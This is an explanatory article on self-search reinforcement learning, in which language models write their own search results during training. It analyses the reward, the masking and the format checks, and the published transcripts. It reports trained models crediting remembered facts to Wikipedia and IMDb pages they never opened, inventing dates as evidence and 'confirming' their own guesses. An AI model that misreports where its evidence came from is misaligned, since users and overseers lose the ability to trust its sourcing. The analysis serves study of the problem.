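# Self-search reinforcement learning and the confusion of remembered knowledge with retrieved evidence

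## What is self-search reinforcement learning?

Self-search reinforcement learning is a way of training a language model to use a search engine without connecting it to one. During training, the model writes a search query, writes the search results itself from what it learned from earlier training text, and then answers the question. Its developers may connect it to a real search engine afterwards. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) named the method in *SSRL* and presented it as a cheap and stable substitute for training on live search.

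Throughout training, such a model sees its own recollections where search results would normally appear. When it later receives real search results, it might credit remembered facts to sources it never opened, cite pages that do not exist, or lose track of what it retrieved. No controlled experiment appears to have isolated this effect. The available evidence is indirect and comes from transcripts published by the method's developers, their models' scores with real search, and studies of search agents trained in other ways.

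### Search agents and checkable answers

A search agent is a language model that issues search queries, reads the results and then answers. Fan and colleagues include a worked transcript for the question "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" Many models can answer it without searching, because their training text mentions often enough that Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen won the prize in 1901 for discovering X-rays. Whatever a model can produce from its trained weights, without looking anything up, is called its parametric memory. This memory has gaps and does not update itself. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) explain in *ZeroSearch* that models are connected to outside text because models with static knowledge tend to produce outdated or invented answers.

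There are two common ways to connect a model to search. In retrieval-augmented generation, software typically searches once, using the question itself as the query, and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with treating search as a tool, where the model decides when to search and what to search for. The difference hardly matters for the question about Röntgen, but it does matter for one of the sample questions in *ZeroSearch*, which asks where Clara Novello's father was born, because the model has to find out who the father was before it can search for his birthplace.

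Reinforcement learning teaches this behaviour by having the model attempt a question several times, scoring each attempt with a program, and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. One complete attempt, from first thought to final answer, is called a rollout. Short factual questions are easy to score because the program only has to compare the model's final answer with the correct one, in this case "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is called an outcome reward. Nobody needs to write out an example search for the agent to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, a survey by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), states formally that a question, its reference answer and a reliable way to compare answers are enough.

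However, an outcome reward does not depend on how the model reached its answer. A rollout that takes Röntgen's name from a search result earns the same reward as one that ignores the result and produces the name from memory.

### Who writes the search results

In Search-R1, a real search system supplies the search results. The model writes some reasoning and then a query between a pair of search tags. At the closing tag, software halts the model, sends the query to the search engine, and inserts the results between another pair of tags. This tagged part of the rollout is the information block. The model then resumes with the block in its context, and either searches again or writes its answer between answer tags. If it does neither, the software inserts a line telling it to rethink. The attempt also ends if the model reaches a cap on the number of actions.

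The agent did not write the text in the information block, so Jin and colleagues leave those tokens out of the training loss, an omission known as the information mask. They argue that optimising the model on text it did not produce can have unintended effects. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents similarly in *ReSearch*, with real retrieval, a reward derived from the final outcome and no worked examples of reasoning, although the search engine in such training is often a retriever over a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

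ZeroSearch puts a second language model where the search engine was, an arrangement known as simulated search. The second model's weights stay fixed while the agent learns. Its prompt casts it as Google and asks for five documents of about 30 words each in reply to the agent's query. The prompt also contains the original question and the correct answer, so the simulator can "find" Röntgen even if its own memory would have failed. One word in the prompt, "useful" or "noisy", controls whether the documents should help. Sun, Qiao and colleagues make the noisy kind more frequent as training goes on, with the probability at step i of m given by

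p(i) = p_start + (p_end − p_start) × (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3

For the 7-billion-parameter agents, the probability rises from 0 to 0.75 during training. It is only 0.25 at the halfway point, so most of the increase in difficulty comes in the second half.

They then tested every agent with real Google results. A 3-billion-parameter agent trained on Google averaged 32.8 per cent exact matches over seven question sets. The same agent averaged 34.5 per cent when trained on documents from a 14-billion-parameter simulator, and 30.5 per cent with a 3-billion-parameter simulator. Agents can evidently learn to use a search engine by training on simulated documents, but those documents can contain errors. One published "useful" output answers a query about second place in the 2018 Tour de France. It correctly lists Tom Dumoulin second but puts Geraint Thomas, who won, third. The document counts as useful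 because it contains the wanted answer, regardless of whether the rest is accurate.

SSRL drops the second model and uses self-search, in which the agent writes both the query and the information block in one continuous text, with no software interrupting it. This takes only a small change to the Search-R1 prompt. Instead of stating that the search engine will return the top results, the SSRL prompt includes the instruction "you should return the top searched results". In the Nobel transcript, a trained 3-billion-parameter model writes the query "first Nobel Prize in Physics" and then three numbered results. All three name Röntgen and 1901, and the third repeats the first word for word. The results are one memory written out three times, though a reader who took the block at face value would count them as three that agree.

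Fan and colleagues mask the self-written block as well, and they supplement the outcome reward with a format reward for using the required tags in the required order. Afterwards, they can replace the self-written results in that block with real ones. They call this step sim-to-real, a term borrowed from robotics.

| Method | Who writes the information block in training | Can it contain facts the agent lacks? | Label used by Fan and colleagues |
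| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 | A search engine, or a retriever over a text collection | Yes | Full-real search |
| ZeroSearch | A separate, fixed language model | Yes, including the correct answer | Semi-real search |
| SSRL | The agent itself | No | Full-sim search |

### Why developers avoid real search in training

The most obvious reason is cost. Sun, Qiao and colleagues estimate that one training run of 200 steps, with 64 questions per step and five rollouts per question, sends about 64,000 queries. A commercial service that resells Google results would charge roughly 587 dollars for these, or a little under one cent per query. Renting the hardware for a simulator costs between 18 and 71 dollars, depending on the simulator's size. The Google price is affordable for a single run, but it covers only one search per rollout, and it rises with more steps, larger batches and questions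 that need several searches.

The evidence on speed is limited. Live search can slow training because search services limit the rate of requests and the agent has to wait for each reply, but the cost comparison in *ZeroSearch* lists about 12 hours for every option, including Google. Fan and colleagues report the clearest saving, with SSRL needing 5.53 times less training time than ZeroSearch on an 8-billion-parameter model. However, ZeroSearch uses a simulator, so this result doesn't directly show how much time SSRL saves over live search.

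Live search can also make training less stable, because page quality varies from query to query and the developer can't control it. Sun, Qiao and colleagues argue that poor documents early in training can keep an agent from learning the task, while documents that are too good later on leave it little to learn. Their reward curves are smoother with simulated search than with a real engine.

Self-search makes these savings but limits which questions are useful for training. Li and colleagues want training questions for research agents to be ones that a model cannot answer from parametric memory alone. SSRL, by contrast, gets its training signal from questions that the model can answer from memory at least sometimes. If the model cannot recall the answer, the search results it writes for itself will not contain it either, except by a lucky guess, and the rollout fails.

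### Earlier methods that write passages from memory

Having a model write a passage before it answers is an older idea than any of these methods. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares it to a closed-book exam, where a student asked for the tenth decimal of π may not know it outright but can recite the opening digits and count. Reciting passages and then answering from them raised exact-match accuracy on a standard question set from 31.5 to 35.8 per cent for one model, Codex. In one variant, the model first generated a "passage hint", such as the page title, section and paragraph number of a Wikipedia article, and then the passage itself, so it gave a precise location for text that nobody had looked up. The paper also warns that if the recitation contains wrong facts, the answering step will not detect them and will tend to produce a wrong answer.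 *Generate rather than Retrieve* (Yu, Iter and colleagues, 2022) proposes model-written context as an alternative to retrieved documents, and ZeroSearch cites it for the premise that a model can write relevant documents for a query. *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses invented text more cautiously. Its system writes a hypothetical document, which the paper says "may contain false details", converts it into a numerical vector, and uses the vector to find real documents that resemble it. In self-search, by contrast, the agent reads the invented text itself before answering.

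### Provenance and support

The provenance of a claim is its source, either a fetched page or parametric memory. Support is whether a cited page agrees with the claim. The two are easy to confuse because they often coincide, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from cases where they do not.

Suppose an agent recalls that Röntgen won the first Nobel Prize in Physics and writes this down with a link to a page about the 1901 award. The page supports the claim, but the claim's provenance is memory, so the link misleads anyone who takes it for a record of what the agent consulted. Now suppose the agent fetches two pages, takes Röntgen's name from the first, and cites the second, which covers only the chemistry prize. The claim's provenance is then a fetched page, but the cited page doesn't support it.

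Anyone can check whether a page supports a claim by opening the page. Checking provenance requires at least a log of what the software fetched, and even that may not be enough. If the agent fetched a page that gives Röntgen's name and also had the name in memory, the log cannot show which source produced the answer. Truth is separate from both support and provenance. For example, the simulated Tour de France document supports the false claim that Geraint Thomas finished third.

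### Three possible errors

One possible error is for the agent to credit remembered content to a source it didn't retrieve. For example, the agent might write "according to the Nobel Foundation, Röntgen won in 1901" when no page from the Nobel Foundation entered the rollout. The fact may be true, and the foundation may well publish it, but the agent falsely implies that it got the fact there.

Citing an imagined page goes further, since the agent gives a title or web address for a document that never existed. This error is the easiest to catch from outside, but a dead link alone doesn't prove it because real pages also disappear.

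The agent may also misremember a real page it fetched, attributing to it something it does not contain. For example, the page might give Röntgen's name and the year of the award but not the reason for it, and the agent might then report that the page gives his discovery of X-rays as the reason. If the agent goes on to reason from this added detail as if it were in the retrieved text, it commits evidence fabrication.

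The reasons to expect self-search to encourage all this, like the reasons against, come from the method's design rather than from measured error rates. The training prompt tells the model to present what it remembers as search results, and text that imitates search results may well imitate their source names too. The reward does not distinguish a recited answer from a retrieved one. Self-written results are never empty and never report a blocked site, so the agent gets no practice in admitting that a search failed. When Fan and colleagues later insert real results, they first remove patterns that were absent from the training data, which makes real evidence look more like the self-written kind. If the software fails to stop the model after a query, the model has already learned to continue and write the results itself.

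There are also good reasons to think otherwise. The information mask keeps the loss from directly reinforcing the wording of the self-written results. Agents in this kind of training give short answers without citations, so inventing references earns no reward. The model may simply learn to rely on whatever is in the information block, which would be useful once software fills the block with real pages. Fan and colleagues list a potential reduction in hallucination, the production of false content, among the method's benefits.

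Language models without self-search training can also make all three errors, so finding one in an SSRL transcript would not show that the training caused it. To test that, researchers would have to train two agents from the same base model on the same questions, one with real search results and one with self-written results, and compare how each describes its sources.

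## How does the training work, and what does the reward check?

Whether self-search training encourages a model to pass off memory as evidence depends largely on what the training rewards. Fan and colleagues published their prompts, reward formula and the code that checks the format of each rollout, so readers can work out which behaviours increase the reward and which don't affect it. These materials don't show how often trained models invent sources, and the accompanying accuracy scores measure only final answers.

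### One rollout from start to finish

In the Nobel transcript, the model first restates the question between think tags and writes that it needs to find out who won. After the query and the three near-identical results, it repeats the first result word for word in a second pair of think tags. It then gives only the name "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" between answer tags.

The model writes the whole rollout in one pass, so each token (a word or part of a word) depends on everything before it. A search engine would receive only the query, but the model still has the question and its initial reasoning in context when it writes the results, so it can write results that fit an answer it was already likely to give.

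Fan and colleagues also tried a version closer to real search, in which they stopped untrained models after each query and asked them separately for relevant documents, up to ten times per question. For the same number of tokens, this found correct answers less often than sampling many complete one-pass rollouts, which are also simpler to run. Appending "Wait, wait, wait" to a response to make the model reconsider didn't help either.

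### Two versions of the prompt

The paper contains two prompts for this format. The main difference is that the SSRL prompt tells the model to return the results itself, while the other says of the search engine that "it will return the top searched results". The SSRL prompt also advises the model to break a multi-step question into parts and search for them one by one.

A model that fills in the information block is following instructions under the SSRL prompt, whereas under the "it will return" prompt it is faking a tool's output. But the SSRL prompt still mentions a search engine and "external knowledge", and it includes no statement that the results come from memory and no instruction to treat them as recollection.

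A caption lists the SSRL prompt for both training and inference (use of the model after training). The appendix lists the "it will return" prompt for the ZeroSearch baseline, an untrained baseline that reasons step by step, and the repeated-sampling experiments, in which untrained models attempted each question up to 1,024 times. The paper contradicts itself on repeated sampling, because one section of the main text presents the SSRL prompt as the template and the next refers readers to the appendix. The paper lists no separate prompt for sim-to-real tests. If the SSRL prompt was used there, the model was still instructed to return the results itself while software was supplying them.

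### The objective with and without retrieved text

For an agent with a real search engine, Fan and colleagues write the goal of training as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ(y | x; R) ‖ π_ref(y | x; R))

Here x is a question, y is a rollout and R is the retrieved text. The policy π_θ is the model in training, with current weights θ. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward over questions and rollouts. The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, π_ref, which is normally a copy from before training. The coefficient β sets the penalty for moving. It was 0.001 in these experiments, which made the penalty light.

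For self-search, R disappears:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x))

The paper justifies dropping R by saying that the self-written results follow the same distribution as the rest of the model's output. The algebra is fine, but R was the only way for facts from outside the model to enter a rollout. Without it, the information block depends only on the prompt, the weights and chance. The only outside fact left is the reference answer, which enters through the reward after the rollout has ended.

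The information block may still help the model answer, because writing down related facts can lead it to recall one it would miss if it answered directly. The accuracy scores are consistent with this. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary step-by-step prompt and no search tags, the instruction-tuned 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models averaged 26.5 and 38.6 per cent exact matches over six question sets. With SSRL they averaged 35.2 and 43.1 per cent. But the prompt and the required format both differ between the two setups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the block's contribution to the gain.

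Dropping R also lets training change the search results themselves. An agent with a real search engine can get better results only by writing a better query, but an agent that writes its own results can also increase its reward by changing their content. This is a real improvement if the agent's recall becomes more accurate. However, the objective gives the same reward to accurate recall and convenient invention whenever both lead to the same final answer.

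### Four possible rewards

The reward combines two yes-or-no tests, one for the answer and one for the format.

| Final answer | Format | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Correct | 1 |
| Correct | Incorrect | 0.9 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 0.1 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 0 |

In other words, a correct answer is worth 0.9, a correct format is worth 0.1, and the two add up. (Another equation in the paper gives −1 for a wrong answer, but the combined reward never falls below 0.)

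These values make guessing worthwhile at any level of confidence. Suppose the model uses the right format and has probability p of guessing correctly. Its expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9p

If the model answers "I do not know", it earns 0.1. A guess with a one in a hundred chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.109, which is slightly more. Many systems that reward only correct answers also favor guessing. This matters more than usual in self-search because the model will often write supporting "evidence" for its guess before answering.

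The format reward makes up a tenth of the maximum reward, but when Fan and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell on all six question sets and the rollouts grew much longer. They argue that the tags keep the model's reasoning organised and help it draw on what it knows.

### What the format checker tests

The published checker is a short program that checks the tags and runs a few simple tests on the text between them. A rollout must begin with a think section and end with an answer section. No section may be empty, and a query must fit on one line. The checker also rejects placeholder phrases such as "your query" and "your information", presumably to stop the model from copying a template instead of filling it in. An information block must directly follow every search, and both pairs of tags must be closed.

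That last rule is the only one that connects a query to its results, and it concerns only position. The checker doesn't compare the block with any document, test whether the results answer the query, or look for the final answer in the block. A block would pass if it repeated one sentence three times, credited its results to a nonexistent website, or contained only a full stop, since one visible character makes it non-empty.

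The visible rules don't require a search. A rollout with one think section and one answer section passes because it has the minimum four tags in the right order. An information block with no query before it would also pass, because the program checks what follows a search but not what precedes an information block. The lack of a search requirement may help explain why searches dropped to zero late in training when Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3 models. They attribute the drop to the models following instructions less well, and say the required tags may have conflicted with the format Qwen3 already used for calling tools.

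Neither the answer test nor the format test depends on where a statement came from. Self-search also leaves no log of fetched pages that a reward could use to check a statement's source.

### Five rollouts on one question

The main training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It compares several rollouts on the same question with one another. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes it as a "critic-free" way to cut training costs, which means that it doesn't train a second network to estimate how well the model is doing. The average reward of the group serves as the standard instead. In its usual form, GRPO gives each rollout an advantage equal to

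(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Fan and colleagues use groups of five rollouts. The invented group below, for the Nobel question, shows which differences between rollouts change the reward.

| Information block | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
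| Röntgen won in 1901 for discovering X-rays | Röntgen | 1 | +1.22 |
| An imaginary encyclopaedia entry: Röntgen won for discovering radioactivity | Röntgen | 1 | +1.22 |
| Henri Becquerel won in 1901 | Becquerel | 0.1 | −0.74 |
| No reliable result found | I do not know | 0.1 | −0.74 |
| Missing, although the model wrote a query | Becquerel | 0 | −0.96 |

The mean reward is 0.44 and the population standard deviation is about 0.459, so a reward of 1 becomes (1 − 0.44) / 0.459, or roughly +1.22. The true evidence and the invented evidence receive the same advantage. The honest admission of ignorance and the confident error about Becquerel also receive the same advantage as each other. Some programs divide by the sample standard deviation, which would shrink all five advantages but leave these pairs equal. Fan and colleagues also tried four other training algorithms, including proximal policy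 optimisation (PPO), which does use a critic. A different algorithm uses the reward differently, but the true and invented evidence would still receive the same reward.

The training does have some tendency to favour the truth, because over thousands of questions accurate recollections should lead to correct answers more often than false ones do. In the example, the false claim about Becquerel led to a wrong answer and a negative advantage. The outcome reward therefore favours accuracy in any fact that the answer depends on, but not in details that leave the answer unchanged, such as the reason for the prize or the name of the encyclopaedia. Source names are almost always details of this kind, because a model can credit the same fact to a real page, an imaginary page or no page at all and still give the same answer.

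An answer can sometimes be marked correct even when a crucial fact behind it is wrong. One question in the paper asks whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Both are American, so the correct answer is yes. In a published attempt from the repeated-sampling experiments, the model wrote that Derrickson was Canadian and Wood was American, and it answered no. If it had written that both men were Canadian, it would have answered yes and been marked correct.

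The group comparison can also reinforce wrong answers. Suppose all five answers are wrong and four rollouts have the correct format. The rewards are then 0.1 four times and 0 once, with a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The four correctly formatted rollouts each receive an advantage of +0.5, and the other receives −2. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a small formatting bonus into substantial reinforcement of four wrong rollouts, including any false reasoning they contain. Once the model reliably produces the correct format, five wrong answers would all earn 0.1 and their advantages would be zero, so this effect should be strongest early in training.

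Groups without a correct answer are probably common at that stage. In the repeated-sampling experiments, the untrained 3-billion-parameter Llama model found the correct answer at least once in four attempts on 25.9 per cent of questions, and at least once in eight attempts on 31.3 per cent. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 38.0 and 42.9 per cent. Those experiments used benchmark questions and slightly different sampling settings, so they only roughly indicate how often a training group of five would contain a correct answer, but they suggest that the smaller model would start with no correct rollout to learn from on most questions.

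### Why agent training masks search results

Ordinary agent training masks search results because the model didn't write them. The mathematical reason lies in the log-probability of a rollout, which is a sum of two parts:

log p(y | x) = Σ log π_θ(model's tokens) + Σ log p_engine(result tokens)

Training changes the weights θ to make rewarded choices more likely. The second sum doesn't depend on θ, because changing the weights doesn't change what the search engine returns for a given query. Its gradient is zero, so the result tokens should contribute nothing to the policy update. The information mask excludes them from it.

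Without the mask, the training program would treat a web page as text the model had written. After a successful rollout, it would make the model more likely to produce the page's text after a similar query, which would teach the model to write search results instead of waiting for them. After a failed rollout, it would make that text less likely, even if the page was accurate and the model had misread it.

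This justification does not apply to self-search. The model generates the words in the information block, so their probability depends on θ, and the exact gradient of the self-search objective includes them. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that training on the whole rollout would be a natural choice, but they mask the block. This leaves out part of the gradient and treats the model's recollections as if they had come from outside.

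### What the mask can and cannot prevent

The mask does limit one kind of harm. In the invented group above, it keeps the update from directly making the imaginary encyclopaedia entry more likely, even though that rollout earned a high reward. When a rollout fails for some other reason, the mask also prevents the update from directly making its accurate recollections less likely.

However, the mask covers only the text inside the information block, and the model can repeat that text elsewhere. In the Nobel transcript, the model copies its first search result into its next thought. During training, the loss would exclude such a sentence in the information block but include it when the model repeats it inside the think tags. If the second rollout in the example went on to reason "according to the encyclopaedia, Röntgen won", the training would reinforce that sentence, which attributes the model's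 own memory to a source.

The same weights produce every part of the rollout, so an update that changes how the model writes queries and answers can also change how it writes search results, even though no loss applies to the results directly. Because the model learns to write its answer with those results in context, training can also teach it to rely on them. That would be a useful habit if the results later came from real pages, but a poor one if the model kept generating them itself.

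Fan and colleagues describe masking the tokens enclosed by the information tags, which suggests that the tags themselves remain in the loss. If they do, every successful search trains the model to open an information block after a query and begin writing results.

The mask is used only in the training calculation, and the model never sees it. Self-written and retrieved results have the same tags, so nothing in the text indicates which kind the model is reading.

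### Experiments with and without the mask

In Fan and colleagues' main comparison, masking improved accuracy for both Llama models, and the 8-billion-parameter model also searched more often with the mask. The researchers suggest that the mask stops the model from just copying the retrieved information and makes it reason more thoroughly. The copied sentence in the Nobel transcript shows that the model can still copy after training, at least on an easy question. The comparison measured accuracy and search counts, so it does not show whether the mask made the self-written results more truthful.

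The result changed when the models were trained without reference answers, and three of the four did better without the mask. In this approach, called test-time reinforcement learning, the model attempts each test question 32 times. Its most common answer stands in for the correct one, and the model earns a reward for matching it.

| Model | Average exact match with mask (%) | Average exact match without mask (%) |
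| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 54.9 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.7 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 40.5 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.3 | 48.4 |

Fan and colleagues call the scores without masking slightly better, although the gap for the larger Qwen model is 9.1 percentage points. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from ordinary SSRL, because here the models trained on the test questions, though without the official answers. Whether masking self-written search results helps evidently depends on the model and the kind of reward.

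Majority voting also removes the last outside check, the reference answer, which was the only fact in ordinary SSRL that didn't come from the model. The model now supplies that answer too. If it recalls the same wrong answer most of the time, training will reward the mistake. Fan and colleagues had already seen signs of this problem in untrained models, where voting over more answers brought only marginal gains. They suggest that the same wrong answers kept recurring. Training with majority voting still raised average accuracy well above its starting point, so the majority must have been a useful guide on many questions, but these runs also collapsed more often.

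### A frozen copy as the search engine

Another experiment separates the agent from the writer of its search results. Fan and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model, with its weights from before training, fill in the information block while the agent continued to learn. Rewards stagnated or dropped sharply after about 100 training steps. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 21.9 per cent instead of 35.2, and the 8-billion-parameter model 22.4 per cent instead of 43.1. Untrained versions of the two models, reasoning step by step, scored 20.7 and 25.0 per cent, so training with a frozen copy brought almost no benefit to the smaller model and left the larger one worse off. Both Qwen models declined as well. (For the larger one the paper prints an average of 22.6 per cent, but its six scores average 18.9.)

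One possible explanation is that SSRL improves the search results the model writes, even though the mask keeps them out of the loss. A frozen copy couldn't improve in this way. If this explanation is right, the mask doesn't isolate the information block from training, and the model could learn bad habits in writing results as well as better recall.

The experiment is inconclusive because it changed more than the weights of the model that writes the search results. A separate provider requires the agent to stop and wait for each set of results, whereas ordinary SSRL produces everything in one pass. The training runs also broke down, and a failed run is weak evidence of how well its parts would have worked under stable conditions. A fixed provider isn't always harmful. ZeroSearch uses one, and in Fan and colleagues' tests its instruction-tuned agents reached 28.5 and 41.5 per cent on the same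 Llama models. Those agents had the advantage of a simulator tuned to imitate Google, and of real Google results during the final test.

### When one model plays both agent and environment

In self-search, a model writes text both as the agent, deciding what to do next, and as the environment, reporting what happened as a result. Research in areas other than search shows how a model can confuse the two roles.

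In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) wanted to train an agent to play text-adventure games using its earlier attempts, without playing the game again. In these games, the player types commands and the game describes the outcome. In one version of the method, the same model, with the same weights, chose the commands under one prompt and predicted the game's replies under another. They published two examples of what went wrong. The games involve no search engine and the model had no SSRL training, so the examples illustrate a risk of using one model for both roles but can't count as effects of self-search.

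In the first example, the agent is in a closet and tries dancing. The model, writing as the game, replies that dancing isn't possible there and then awards ten points for it. On its next turn as the agent, the model takes the points as proof that silly actions earn points, and tries singing. It is acting on an observation it invented, much as a model might base an answer on a search result it invented.

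In the second example, the model mixes up the roles of environment and agent. After the command "go west", it describes a closet with a small black pistol in it, as the game would. It then adds the agent's next move, taking the pistol, inside answer tags. In later turns, the whole passage, including the agent's move, would count as output from the game.

Gou and colleagues don't estimate how often such errors occur, but they compared training methods that relied on model-written replies to different degrees. The agent did better with earlier attempts in context, and they measured how much of that improvement it kept after training, when the attempts were no longer available. Across five games, it kept an average of 83.8 per cent when the training examples contained no model-written replies, and 57.3 per cent when each contained one. In the detective game from which both examples above come,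 long sequences of model-written replies reduced the figure to 19.2 per cent. In one of the five games, however, a single model-written reply gave a much better result than none.

SSRL's format checker would catch the pistol error in its original form, because an answer tag inside an information block breaks the required order and lowers the rollout's reward by 0.1. But the model can make the same error without the tags if it decides on an answer and then writes it into the block as an ordinary search result. The checker would accept that rollout, which would receive the full reward if the answer were correct.

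## Do the trained models credit sources they never consulted?

At least one SSRL-trained model did. Fan and colleagues published five transcripts of such models answering questions by self-search, and in one of them the model credits its results to Wikipedia and the film database IMDb six times without opening either site. The final answers in all five transcripts match the reference answers, but at least three transcripts contain a false statement in their information blocks.

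These five transcripts are the most direct evidence available, and four more from untrained models allow a rough comparison. The developers chose all nine as illustrations, so the transcripts show what such models can write but not how often.

### Six credits for one memory

The same trained 3-billion-parameter Llama that answered the Nobel question was also asked who plays the mouse in *Alice in Wonderland*. It first interpreted the question as being about the 2010 film, although the question didn't mention a year. It then wrote a query and three results, all naming Barbara Windsor. The three results are the same sentence except for the site credited, which is Wikipedia in the first and third and IMDb in the second.

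The model's next reasoning step was "I need to verify if this information is correct". It searched again with slightly different words and repeated its earlier sentence three times, crediting IMDb twice and Wikipedia once. It then answered "Barbara Windsor".

Windsor did voice the Dormouse in that film, and both sites very probably list her, so anyone who checked the attributions would likely find support for them. They are still false, because the name came from the model's memory and not from those sites.

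The wording of the results also suggests that the model was elaborating on its own text. Neither query mentions 2010, yet all six results specify the 2010 film, the version the model had assumed in its opening thought. The results also use the question's term, "the mouse", where a page about the film would probably use "the Dormouse".

All six credits are inside information blocks, which the mask covers during training. The model's later thoughts repeat the claim about Windsor without naming a site, and the final answer is only her name. A user would see the false credits only if they opened the full record to check the answer.

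The mask does not cover a vaguer kind of credit. In a transcript from a trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the thoughts include "Based on the information" and "Based on all the information". These phrases name no source, but they present remembered knowledge as if it were evidence the model had consulted.

### How repeated searches create false confirmation

Agreement between sources is good evidence when each source could have been wrong separately. Suppose, for illustration, that a source names the right actor 80 per cent of the time, so the odds that it is right are 4 to 1. If three such sources work independently and agree, the odds become at least 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. With six, they become at least 4,096 to 1. But if all six repeat a single memory that is right 80 per cent of the time, the odds are still 4 to 1. (Real websites are usually somewhere in between, because they copy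 from one another.)

The six results about Windsor are much closer to the copied case than to the independent one they resemble. A model can easily repeat text that has just appeared in its context, and Windsor's name was already in the context four times when the model searched again. The second search was therefore neither a fresh attempt to remember nor a check against an outside source.

A repeated self-search can be useful, because the model might recall something different the second time and notice the conflict. Fan and colleagues report that the larger Llama model learned late in training to break questions into parts and reflect on its own work, and they credit these habits with improving its performance. In the published self-search transcripts, however, no repeated search changes an answer.

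Choosing an answer before checking it can make false confirmation more likely. When Fan and colleagues trained models by majority voting, they noticed that smaller models tended to do this on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions. The models picked a candidate first and then checked whether it met the requirements. This can be sensible with a real search engine, because the results may rule the candidate out. In self-search, the model writes the search results itself after choosing the candidate, as it did with a footballer in one published transcript.

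### Correct answers with false evidence

Windsor's role is at least true. In two other transcripts, the trained models reached correct answers from evidence that contains plain factual errors.

| What the trained model wrote as a search result | The fact | Final answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plant genus Dictyosperma belongs to the asparagus family | It belongs to the palm family | Dictyosperma and Huernia are both genera (correct) |
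| Aryeh Ben-Eliezer's date of birth is 15 October 1937 | 16 December 1913 | Ben-Eliezer is older than Jason Pociask (correct) |
| Jason Pociask's date of birth is 19 July 1971 | 9 February 1983 | The same answer |

The error about Dictyosperma didn't affect the answer, because the question was only whether two names are both genera. The model then wrote a second result saying that Dictyosperma is "indeed" a genus of plants. The word "indeed" would be odd in a page from a search engine, because it reads as a reply to the question.

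The birth dates matter more, because the answer depends on them. Ben-Eliezer was an Israeli politician and Pociask is a retired American football player. The model got the day, month and year wrong for both men. If its date for Ben-Eliezer were right, he would have become acting leader of the political party Herut at the age of 13. The men were born about 69 years apart, and the invented dates reduce that to about 34, but Ben-Eliezer is still the older man. Any other pair of dates in that order would have led to the same answer.

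This model also ran a second search to check Ben-Eliezer's year of birth. It produced the same false date, but its wording became more certain, and it wrote that it could now "definitively" say he was older. It never checked Pociask's date.

The same Qwen model searched three times to find out when Philadelphia last won American football's Super Bowl. One result makes the contradictory claims that the Eagles haven't won since 1980 and that their last win was in 2017, yet the model's next reasoning step uses the results as confirmation of 2017. The third set of results shifts to the city's basketball and ice hockey teams. A real search engine might well return such loosely related facts, so the results look realistic even where they don't help answer the question.

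These examples show why a correct answer is weak evidence that the block it is based on is accurate. When a question asks which of two people is older, random birth dates would give the right answer about half the time. Questions that ask for a name or a number are harder to get right by chance, but even there the model can include errors alongside the right answer.

### Untrained models invent results too

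The four transcripts from models without self-search training show that models were already inventing search results. For two of the transcripts, Fan and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B, a larger model, to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*, once with its extended reasoning mode on and once with it off.

With extended reasoning on, the model wrote in its thinking that it didn't remember any film with that exact title. When it then searched, it filled that gap by writing three numbered results with titles, years and directors. Two of them named Andrzej Munk as director. In the results of another search, the model named his mother as Elżbieta Munk and gave a short account of her life and death.

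With extended reasoning off, the same model credited the film to Andrzej Wajda and gave his mother's name as Jadwiga Wajda, adding a maiden name and a career as a teacher. The reference answer is Małgorzata Braunek, so both answers are wrong. Each rollout looks reasonably coherent on its own, and readers can see how unreliable the evidence is only by comparing the two. A model has more chance to contradict itself when it starts again without the earlier text than when it searches again within the same rollout, although errors stored in the weights can still recur.

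In the run with extended reasoning, the model also wrote a search result stating that only limited information had been found about another director's mother. At least when untrained, then, a model can write results that report a failed search. However, the model ignored this result and answered with the name it had invented for Munk's mother.

The other two untrained transcripts concern the nationalities of Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood. In the one that wrongly says Derrickson is Canadian, the model wrote five numbered documents about him. The second supports the error with a more specific false claim, that he grew up in Ontario. The model was partly following instructions when it invented this material, since the separate prompt for this setup asks for five useful documents.

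In the other transcript, the model correctly found that both men were American, and Fan and colleagues then added their "wait" phrase to make it reconsider. The model searched for the meanings of "American", "same" and "nationality", then repeated its answer without checking either man again.

One of the five trained transcripts credits a named website, and none of the four untrained ones does. This is no evidence that training caused the habit. If training made no difference and exactly one of the nine transcripts contained such credits, it would be a trained one with probability 5/9. The models, questions and prompts also differ between the groups. Even if the five trained transcripts were a random sample, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.5 to 72 per cent.

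Fan and colleagues do not report how often the model names sources before and after training. Counting would be fairly easy, because self-search needs no search engine and a program can find phrases such as "according to". Giving the same model the same questions and prompt before and after training would show whether it credited sources more often afterward, but not whether self-search was the reason.

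### Does the method reduce hallucination?

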